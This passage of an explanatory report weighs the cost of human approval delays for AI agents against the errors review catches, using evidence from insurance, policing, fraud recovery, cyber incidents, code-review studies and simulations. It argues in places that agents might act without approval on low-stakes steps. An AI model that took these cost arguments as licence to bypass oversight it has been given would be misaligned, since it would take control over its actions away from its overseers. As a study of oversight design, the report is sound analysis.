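American health insurers often require a doctor to get approval, called prior authorisation, before they will pay for an expensive drug, scan or operation. This resembles an AI agent's wait for approval more closely than an ambulance journey does, because the doctor has already chosen the treatment and needs only permission.

Prior authorisation can harm patients through both delay and refusal. Suppose an insurer takes two weeks to decide each of 1,000 requests, then approves 900 and refuses 100. Each treatment is worth $10,000 to the patient if it starts at once, and 2% less after a two-week wait. The 900 approved patients lose $180,000 in total from the delay, and the 100 refused patients lose $1 million. Answering within a day would remove nearly all of the loss from delay but none of the loss from refusals.

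For a faster-moving illness, the delay becomes the larger cost. If a two-week wait removes 30% of the benefit, the delay costs $2.7 million, while the refusals still cost $1 million. The refusals would cost less if some of the refused treatments were useless, since the review is meant to stop those.

Patients who give up are easy to misclassify. If 50 of the 900 abandon the treatment during the two weeks, each loses the full $10,000, and the cost of delay in the slow-moving illness rises from $180,000 to $670,000. The insurer may still record those 50 as approvals. Some doctors may also stop requesting treatments they expect the insurer to refuse, which leaves no request to count.

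Comparing patients who needed authorisation with those who didn't would measure all of these effects together. To separate them, a researcher needs the dates of the request, decision and treatment for every request, including those refused or abandoned. The researcher also has to allow for severity bias, because an insurer may answer urgent requests first. A firm that reviews an AI agent's proposals needs the same kind of records.

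### Police on either side of a boundary

*The Effect of Police Response Time on Crime Clearance Rates* (Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier, 2018) found that faster response helps police clear crimes, using records of more than 300,000 crimes in Greater Manchester from 2008 to 2014. For decades, most criminologists had believed that faster response did little to catch offenders, largely because of a 1970s study in Kansas City that found no link between officers' travel time and arrests.

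Police response times are far from random. Officers may respond slowly if a burglar left long ago, since they are unlikely to catch him, or if a security guard is already holding a shoplifter, since he can't get away. They will probably fail to solve the burglary but will almost certainly solve the shoplifting.

Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier got around this by using the force's internal boundaries. Greater Manchester has 11 police divisions, and each sends its own officers, often from a station, so neighbours on opposite sides of a boundary may live at very different distances from the stations that serve them. The researchers divided the city into cells of 556 by 332 metres, with about 500 residents each, and compared crimes within the same cell. They also allowed for differences between divisions, in case some were better at solving crimes.

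The method first measures how much distance slows the response, and then how much it lowers the share of crimes solved. The effect of response time is the ratio of the two:

effect = change in share solved / change in response time.

Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier compared crimes on either side of a boundary, where extra distance slowed the police response on one side. Their preferred estimate is that a 10% slower response reduces the share of crimes the police solve by 4.7 percentage points. This is a large effect, because the police solved about 38% of all the crimes and 10% of the median response time of 17 minutes is less than two minutes.

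An ordinary regression on the same records gives only 0.49 points, about a tenth as much. Part of the gap may come from biases that the boundary method removes. But that method also gives most weight to crimes where distance changes the response time, which the researchers suggest may be the crimes where speed matters most. The larger figure also can't be extrapolated to long delays, because it would imply that doubling the response time cuts the share of crimes solved from 38% to about 5%.

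The result also depends on distance affecting the outcome only through response time. If criminals near a police station were easier to identify for some other reason, the estimate would be too high. To test for this, Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier used police stations that had no response officers, since being close to one shouldn't speed up the response.

They also investigated why the older Kansas City study found no link between response speed and arrests. They sorted their own response times into three broad categories, counted only immediate arrests and cut their sample to the size of the Kansas City one. No single change made the link statistically insignificant, but all three together did. A firm with a few hundred approvals and rough timings could likewise fail to detect harm from delay.

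Delays seem to matter most in the first few minutes. Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier therefore used percentage changes in response time, so that going from 5 minutes to 10 counts the same as going from 30 to 60. When officers arrived sooner, they were more likely to make an arrest on the spot, and victims and witnesses were more likely to name a suspect. The effect was larger for thefts than for violent crimes. They also cite a study of robberies in Milan, where police solved 30% fewer of the robberies that happened around a shift change.

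Manchester's call handlers already sort calls partly by how much harm a delay would do. An immediate threat of violence or a crime in progress gets a response target of 15 minutes. The target is 60 minutes if there is concern for someone's safety or if evidence or witnesses would probably be lost after an hour. Other calls can wait longer.

The researchers estimate that hiring one more response officer would prevent future crime costing 170% of the officer's payroll cost. They also note a drawback to responding quickly, citing Weisburd (2016), which found that officers who leave their patrol areas to answer calls leave those areas open to opportunistic crime.

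### Getting stolen money back

When someone transfers money to a fraudster, the bank can freeze it while it is still in the receiving account. Recovery becomes much harder once the fraudster moves the money, so a request to freeze the account has an uncertain deadline.

The FBI runs a scheme for freezing such payments through its Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the scheme handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives a rate of 61% for transfers within the United States. Subtracting the domestic figures from the totals leaves a rate of about 52% for international transfers.

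These rates don't apply to stolen money in general, because the FBI sends a freeze request only for transfers that meet its criteria. Victims reported $3.05 billion in losses from just one type of fraud, business email compromise, in which a fraudster impersonates someone the victim expects to pay.

The published totals also don't divide recoveries by how soon the victim reported the fraud. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, helps recover money sent abroad. It says only that it is most likely to succeed if law enforcement hears of the transfer within 72 hours (FinCEN, 2026). In its review of the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN (2026) reported that its partners froze $182 million of the $363 million in its cases, but it didn't break these figures down by time either.

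CertifID's *Wire transfer fraud recovery* gives a much shorter window. It quotes Matt O'Neill, a former US Secret Service official, who said that the success rate typically fell to "low single digits" after 24 hours. This is weak evidence for an exact figure because it is one official's recollection, on the website of a company that sells protection against wire fraud.

If recovery starts at 60% and falls exponentially to 3% after 24 hours, its half-life is about five and a half hours. A bank employee who waits an hour for permission to request a freeze then loses about 12% of what the bank could have recovered. For the FBI's average domestic case of $233,000, an hour's delay at the start loses around $16,000. These are rough estimates, because the true curve could be much steeper or flatter.

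The FBI's recovery rate has fallen since the 2021 fiscal year, when it was 74% according to testimony relayed by the accounting firm Schneider Downs. The drop may reflect a change in the type of theft rather than slower work by the FBI or the banks. The FBI says it now handles more account takeovers, in which a thief may send 50 or more payments at once to different accounts at several banks. A person who approved each freeze separately would struggle to keep up.

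Individual cases vary widely. In August 2025 the FBI received a complaint about a fraudulent house payment of more than $449,000. The victims had already reported it to their bank, and their attorneys had tried to reach the receiving bank without success, yet all the money was still there when the FBI intervened. In another case, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI had asked the receiving bank for a freeze the month before, so the bank already knew about the account and alerted the sending bank in time for a recall.

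Fraud victims often lose more time before they notice the fraud than while waiting for a decision. In a survey of South Korean victims of phone fraud, 26% realised what had happened within 30 minutes and 64% within four hours, but 19% took more than a day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing*. An hour's wait for approval adds little to a day's delay, but it matters much more if an AI system detects the fraud within seconds.

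### Delaying a payment to protect it

Slowing a payment down can help because victims need time to notice a fraud. The Asia Business Daily's *New Voice Phishing Scams on the Rise* describes several ways South Korean banks do this. After a deposit of a million won or more, the recipient can't withdraw the money at a cash machine for 30 minutes. Customers can also choose a delayed transfer, which takes at least three hours to reach the recipient, and they can cancel it until 30 minutes before it is due to arrive.

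A customer who uses the delayed transfer has at least two and a half hours to cancel. Based on the survey figures, between 26% and 64% of victims would notice in time. Suppose one transfer in 5,000 goes to a fraudster, the average loss is $3,000 and half of the victims notice. The delay then saves an average of 30 cents per transfer, so it is worthwhile if customers would pay less than that, on average, to avoid the wait. A three-hour wait might not matter for next month's rent, but it might matter a great deal for a car that someone else is about to buy.

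Korean banks also let customers avoid the wait where they need it least, on transfers to accounts they have named in advance. These transfers go through freely up to the customer's usual limit, while other transfers face tighter limits. So the customer makes one careful decision per recipient instead of one per payment.

Freezing an account quickly protects the fraud victim but may harm an innocent account holder. Criminals sometimes deposit stolen money in the account of someone who has done nothing wrong, and the bank then suspends the account. Until recently, South Korean banks had no deadline for dealing with objections. In May 2026 the country's Financial Supervisory Service announced that account holders would get an answer within five business days, as The Asia Business Daily's *Account Frozen by Voice Phishing?* reports.

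A bank can justify freezing an account on weaker evidence if it reviews the freeze quickly afterwards. Suppose a fraudster would take $10,000 from an account if the bank waited, and freezing the account by mistake costs the holder $1,000 because the review is slow. The bank should freeze the account if the chance of fraud is above 9%. If a quick review cuts the cost of a mistake to $200, the threshold falls to 2%. A bank that let an AI agent freeze accounts without approval would therefore have good reason to hire people to handle objections quickly.

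### Containing a break-in

Speed also seems important when an intruder gets into a company's network, since every hour gives the intruder time to copy more data and do more damage. But the figures companies usually quote for the cost of slow containment come from surveys sponsored by sellers of security products. The surveys compare breaches that firms contained quickly with breaches that took longer. Large breaches take longer to contain and also cost more, so the surveys would find a link even if speed had no effect. This bias exaggerates the value of speed, whereas severity bias in hospitals hides it.

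The FBI received 3,611 complaints about ransomware and 3,963 about data breaches in 2025. Reported losses from the breaches were $435 million, but the FBI doesn't match those losses to how long the intruder had access.

A firm can still work out which actions to authorise in advance without a reliable estimate. Suppose an AI agent suspects that an intruder controls an employee's laptop, and such warnings are correct one time in ten. Disconnecting the laptop wastes $100 of the employee's time if the warning is false, while a real intruder does $2,000 of damage an hour. On average, waiting an hour for approval costs $200 and disconnecting immediately costs $90, so the agent should act at once. If the machine is the server that takes all the firm's orders, and a false alarm costs $50,000, the firm should have someone check first.

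The FBI also recommends dividing a network into segments so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. This limits the damage an intruder can do before anyone notices the break-in and during an hour spent waiting for approval.

The strength of the evidence differs a good deal between these settings:

| Setting | Time scale | Shape of the loss | Size of the effect | Strength of the design |
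|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis treatment in New York | Hours | Gradual | 4% higher odds of death per hour | Large sample, adjusted for recorded severity but not randomised |
| Ambulance antibiotics in the Netherlands | 96 minutes | No loss detected | No improvement in survival | Randomised, but too small to detect the New York effect |
| Police response in Manchester | Minutes | Steepest at the start | 4.7 points fewer crimes solved if the response is 10% slower | Strong natural experiment, reliable only for small changes |
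| Recovery of fraudulent transfers | Hours to days | Probably steep in the first day | Unknown by hour; the FBI froze 58% overall | Official totals and one former official's estimate |
| Containing a network break-in | Hours to months | Unknown | No reliable estimate | Mainly surveys sponsored by sellers |

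## What has been measured in AI-run work itself?

The loss from slow approval is roughly the time approval takes multiplied by the value an action loses for each hour it waits. Researchers have timed approvals in software development, where AI agents already write much of the code, and have measured the value lost to delay in a simulated game and a simulated factory. Multiplying these results would be meaningless because the review times are in hours and the delays on the factory's conveyor belt are in milliseconds.

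### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the shared code. He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 (*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026).

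The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then about 90% of the changes carried a label that marked them as AI-authored, up from almost none. The number of changes had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The company coped mostly by changing who reviewed the code:

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
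|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if reviewers ran short of time, but it doesn't prove that they stopped checking, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

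### Do AI-authored changes wait longer?

He and colleagues compared AI-authored changes with other changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for the number of lines and files. After June 2025, the AI-authored ones took longer at every stage that involved a reviewer:

| Stage | Time for AI-authored changes |
|---|---|
| From the first saved work to the request for review | 3% shorter |
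| From the request to the first human review | 15% longer |
| From the first human review to merging or closing | 20% longer |
| Total | 22% longer |

The regressions use logarithms, so the percentages don't add up across stages and the total can exceed every part. Control delay covers roughly the second and third rows, but the third stage also includes the time authors took to answer comments and any gap between approval and merging.

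The comparison is correlational. The company applied the labels itself, and developers may have given AI the harder tasks, or the safer ones. AI-authored changes drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers took longer to understand them but didn't send them back more often. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code.

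Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. Many said they would put off an AI-authored change, or pass it to someone else, if it lacked a clear reason, evidence of testing or a person accountable for it. This could account for some of the extra delay, but the survey relied on reviewers' own accounts and did not measure how long reviews took.

Converting the percentages into hours also requires a baseline. If a change normally takes ten hours from its first human review to merging, 20% is two hours. He and colleagues report durations mainly for the slowest changes. At the worst point in 2025, one in ten merged changes took more than about 66 hours from first saved work to merging. That figure later fell, but reviewers hadn't become faster. For changes that a person commented on, the same figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026,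 compared with 63 before the surge.

The overall figure fell because fewer changes went through careful review. As an invented example, suppose 48% of changes get a careful review that takes 60 hours, and the rest take 5 hours. The average is 31 hours. If careful reviews slow to 70 hours but only 21% of changes get one, the average drops to 19 hours. A firm that tracked only its average approval time would wrongly conclude that its reviewers had become faster.

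### Did less review let more errors through?

Developers sometimes undo a bad change with another change, called a revert. Reverts stayed roughly flat as a share of all changes, declining slightly. They should have become more common if the lost human reviews had been catching many serious errors.

He and colleagues also found that developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code in the week after merging an AI-authored change than in the week after merging another change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so these developers seem to have been busier in general.

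One explanation is that the missing reviews would have caught few errors that mattered. Another is that automated reviewers caught those errors instead. A third is that the errors are still in the program, because a change is reverted only after someone notices a fault and traces it to that change. He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

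The study measures approval time, the first of the two quantities. It does not estimate what the company lost, in revenue or otherwise, while a change waited.

Longer waits didn't stop the company from doubling its output, either. A developer whose change is in review can start on the next one, so each change may take longer while the number finished per month rises. (The doubling wasn't all due to AI. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output by about 46%, and they stress that developers chose for themselves when and how much to use it.)

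### AI-assisted changes that merge within hours

In open-source projects, where outsiders can propose changes to public code, AI-assisted work has moved much faster than other work. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of these proposals, called pull requests, from the same projects over the same period: those written by people without a recorded AI agent, those written by people and agents together, and those submitted by agents alone.

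| Author | Average time to merge | Merged without any outside comment or review |
|---|---|---|
| Person only | 3.1 days | 20% |
| Person with an AI agent | 0.4 days | 79% |
| AI agent only | 2.4 days | 2% |

The averages for the first two groups combine Gao and colleagues' figures for contributors with different amounts of earlier work on the project. The difference was largest among contributors who had written none of the existing code. Their AI-assisted changes merged in about four hours on average, compared with nearly four days for changes they wrote alone.

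Speed seems to be linked more to the absence of review than to the use of AI. People reviewed or commented on nearly all the merged changes that agents submitted by themselves, and those changes took almost as long as human work. So these results don't contradict He and colleagues, who start timing the review stage only when a person reviews or comments on the change.

Gao and colleagues didn't adjust for task difficulty, and they suspect that people used agents mainly for easy changes. A spelling correction that merges in an hour is little guide to how long a new payment system should take. Like He and colleagues, they measured time but not the value lost during it.

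### More code than releases

If slow human stages hold up AI-assisted work, code should grow more than finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers. They matched these developers with similar ones and followed them as they adopted AI tools. They measured coding activity in commits, the saved units of work that make up a change. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

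The gains were smaller at stages closer to the user. According to MIT Sloan, the extra coding led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, though Quartz (2026) puts the rise in releases at 20%. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one can stand in for the other, and 0.25 means not easily. In a standard production function with this elasticity and equal weights,

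output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is AI effort, H is human effort and both start at 1. Raising A to 2.8, an increase of 180%, raises output by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by just 26%. Doubling human effort as well as raising A to 2.8 would increase output by about 127%. (The equal weights are for illustration and don't come from the paper.)

The gap between code and releases doesn't measure approval delay, because human effort here includes deciding what to build, testing it and finding users for it. A constant delay also can't explain the gap by itself. If every release waits an extra week for approval, each one comes out a week late, but the firm still makes almost as many in a year. The number falls only if reviewers can't keep up with the work, or if developers decide that the extra code isn't worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues measured neither approval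 time nor the value lost per hour of delay, but their result is a reason not to assume that a proposal is worth as much as it was when proposals were scarce.

### Slow decisions and poor decisions in a game

*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) imposed delays in a version of the shooting game Doom that AI researchers use, and measured their effects. The delays lasted milliseconds and came from computers, not from people approving actions.

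Shin and colleagues trained a small program to imitate a "teacher", a script with access to each enemy's exact position. The game ran in real time, so if a decision came late, the player continued its previous action. The learned program could play worse than its teacher because it was slow or because it chose badly. To separate these causes, they added a third player that followed the teacher's rules, but before each action it sent a request to the learned program, waited for the answer and discarded it.

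| Player | Shots that hit |
|---|---|
| Teacher without the wait | 95.5% |
| Teacher with the learned program's wait | 86.8% |
| Learned program | 80.0% |

The first two players make the same kind of decisions at different speeds, so the wait accounts for a drop of 8.7 percentage points. The last two wait about equally long, so poorer decisions lowered the result by another 6.8 points.

The number of points lost to delay depended heavily on the computer. On a second machine, which ran the game more steadily, delay caused no loss, while poorer decisions still caused a loss of 5.6 points. When Shin and colleagues imposed an identical schedule of delays on the players on that machine, the loss over 100 new games was 9.8 points from delay and 5.8 from poorer decisions. Retraining the program on situations from its own play recovered about three points, but it couldn't recover any of the points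 lost to delay.

A common way of testing such programs would have missed the problem because it counts delay only in whole steps of the game, each about 29 milliseconds long, and most of the program's decisions took about 2 milliseconds. The program hit 98.6% of its shots in that test, but 83.8% in live play on the same games. A firm that tests an AI agent on stored cases without accounting for delay could likewise overestimate how well the agent will perform when its actions have to wait.

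Deciding less often sometimes helped. In a scene where the player runs down a corridor, a player that held each action for four extra steps scored 46 points more than one that decided at every step. Acting on old information hurt in the same scene. A player that acted on decisions eight steps old scored 35 points less than one that made fresh decisions and held each for eight steps. The same comparison was inconclusive in the shooting scene.

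### A conveyor belt with a 400-millisecond deadline

Shin and colleagues' second experiment is closer to an approval problem because it has a deadline and a default outcome. In a simulated factory, each part passes a camera and 400 milliseconds later reaches a device that can push it off the belt. If no decision has arrived by then, the part stays on the belt, defective or not. The penalty is 100 units for letting a defect through, 20 for rejecting a good part, and 5 for sending a part to a person for a decision.

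The study tested different decision policies with fixed delays of 0 to 600 milliseconds. One policy was an exact script that knew the true condition of every part, and another was a trained program that read a short description. The study simulated 5,000 parts for each combination of these two policies and a delay.

| Added delay | Cost per part, exact script | Cost per part, trained program |
|---|---|---|
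| 0 ms | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| 200 ms | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| 340 ms | 0.03 | 1.37 |
| 380 ms | 0.03 | 7.52 |
| 400 ms | 7.52 | 7.52 |
| 600 ms | 7.52 | 7.52 |

Delays of up to 380 milliseconds added no cost for the exact script. At 400 milliseconds, every decision was late, every part passed, and the cost jumped to 7.52. With no delay, the trained program's poorer decisions cost about 0.84 units per part, and it let through 11.2% of defective parts. Past the deadline, its mistakes made no difference because its decisions came too late to be used.

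When decisions arrive before the deadline, then, the factory would gain from a more accurate program but not from a faster one, and when they arrive late it would gain only from speed. But a timely decision can still be worse than none. A policy that chose at random without any delay cost 8.87 units per part, more than letting every part through would have cost.

The trained program began missing deadlines before the added delay reached 400 milliseconds because its own response time added to the delay. It usually answered in about 4 milliseconds, but with four simulations running at once, one answer in a hundred took more than 66. At an added delay of 340 milliseconds, it was late for 7.3% of parts, compared with 0.2% when Shin and colleagues ran one simulation at a time. The exact script also missed deadlines when its delay varied randomly. With variation of up to 50 milliseconds either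 way around 360, it was late for 30% of parts and its cost rose from 0.03 to 2.06, although the average delay was well within the limit.

They also tried stopping the belt until each decision arrived. Delay then barely changed the cost per part, but it slowed production. With a delay of 600 milliseconds, the trained program's line handled 60 parts a minute, compared with 250 on a belt that never stopped. Which is better depends on what a part is worth. If each one earns v units before the cost of errors, the two arrangements earn the same when

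250(v − 7.52) = 60(v − 0.90),

or when v is about 9.6. If parts are worth less than that, the factory should stop the belt and wait. If they are worth more, it should keep the belt moving and accept the defects.

These experiments measure the second quantity, the value lost for a given delay, and multiply it by a delay that the researchers chose. The method of changing speed and decision quality separately carries over to approvals, but the numbers are specific to one game and one simulator. Two of the researchers work at the institute that developed the trained program.

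### An automatic check in place of a reviewer

Some deployments avoid most approval delay by giving the final decision to software. Meta uses an AI agent to investigate whether thieves have taken over a business's advertising account, as Palma, Kim and colleagues describe in *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026). The agent collects evidence in 175 seconds on average. A separate program, which combines learned rules with probabilities, then decides in 21 milliseconds. People review only some managed accounts, where a mistake would do the most damage to a real business.

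On a test set of 397 difficult accounts, the agent alone flagged 46 of the 50 that thieves had taken over and 138 that they hadn't. The second program removed 97 of the false alarms and 13 of the correct flags. In the break-even rule's terms, it had a catch rate of 70% and refused 28% of sound actions, with almost no control delay. It is worth using unless missing a takeover does more than about seven and a half times as much harm as wrongly acting against an account.

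Trained human reviewers who judged the same accounts did about as well overall. They raised fewer false alarms than the agent and the second program together but missed more takeovers. Palma and colleagues don't report how long the human reviews took, or how much thieves spend from a stolen account in an hour. The 175 seconds is the agent's working time, so it can't be used as an estimate of approval delay.

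### How a firm could measure the loss

A firm can obtain both quantities from the same set of actions by recording when the agent had each proposal ready, when a reviewer opened it, when the reviewer decided, and when the system carried it out, along with the result, such as whether the customer bought. As with insurers' approvals, the records have to include proposals that reviewers refuse or customers abandon.

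If the firm only recorded timestamps, its data would have the same biases as data on sales leads and hospital records, because reviewers choose what to open first. Randomising the order would remove those biases. The firm sorts proposals by risk as they arrive, then randomly sends half of each risk group to the front of the queue and half to the back. Reviewers shouldn't know which half a proposal belongs to. If all reviews take about equally long, the average wait stays the same, so the experiment needs no extra staff. The firm should leave out urgent cases such as payment blocks, where a longer wait could cause serious harm.

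Suppose the quotation firm does this with 4,000 equally risky quotations and earns $500 from each sale. Leave errors aside for the moment. The results, which are invented, are:

| | Average control delay | Customers who buy | Value per quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the queue | 10 minutes | 39% | $195 |
| Back of the queue | 70 minutes | 34% | $170 |

The loss per hour is the difference in value divided by the difference in delay:

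($195 − $170) / 1 hour = $25 an hour.

The average delay across both groups is 40 minutes, so approval delay costs about $17 per quotation, or roughly $67,000 for all 4,000. The studies of AI-run work have not measured this cost.

With the error figures used earlier, review prevents $48 of harm per quotation and costs $5 of the reviewer's time. After subtracting the loss from delay, the firm is still more than $25 better off per quotation with review than without it. If value falls exponentially, these results imply a half-life of about five hours instead of the assumed 60 minutes, which raises the break-even delay from 22 minutes to about an hour and 50 minutes.

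The estimate would still be rough. With 2,000 quotations in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the five-point difference runs from about two points to eight. That puts the loss between about $10 and $40 an hour, and the break-even delay between about one hour and nearly five. If the average delay is 40 minutes, review is worthwhile at either end of that range. With only 200 quotations in each group, the interval would run from about −4 points to 14, and the firm couldn't tell whether delay did any harm.

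The comparison has to be between the randomly assigned groups, not between quotations sorted by how long they waited. Within either group, difficult quotations may wait longer because reviewers put them aside, and their customers may differ in other ways. Two groups also aren't enough to show the shape of the decay curve. A third group with a delay of several hours would help distinguish a steady decline from a steep early drop that levels off.

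The catch rate should be measured separately. A second person could recheck a random sample of approved quotations from both groups without knowing how long each had waited. If reviewers miss more errors when the queue is long, the sample should show it, provided the firm also records how many proposals were waiting at the time.

A firm that won't randomise could compare busy days with quiet ones, as researchers did with congested chatbots, though customers on busy days may also differ. The software company that He and colleagues studied already records when its developers request, review and merge each change. It would still need to estimate what each change is worth, which is harder for code than for a quotation. It would be easiest to start with repairs to faults that cost a known amount per hour.
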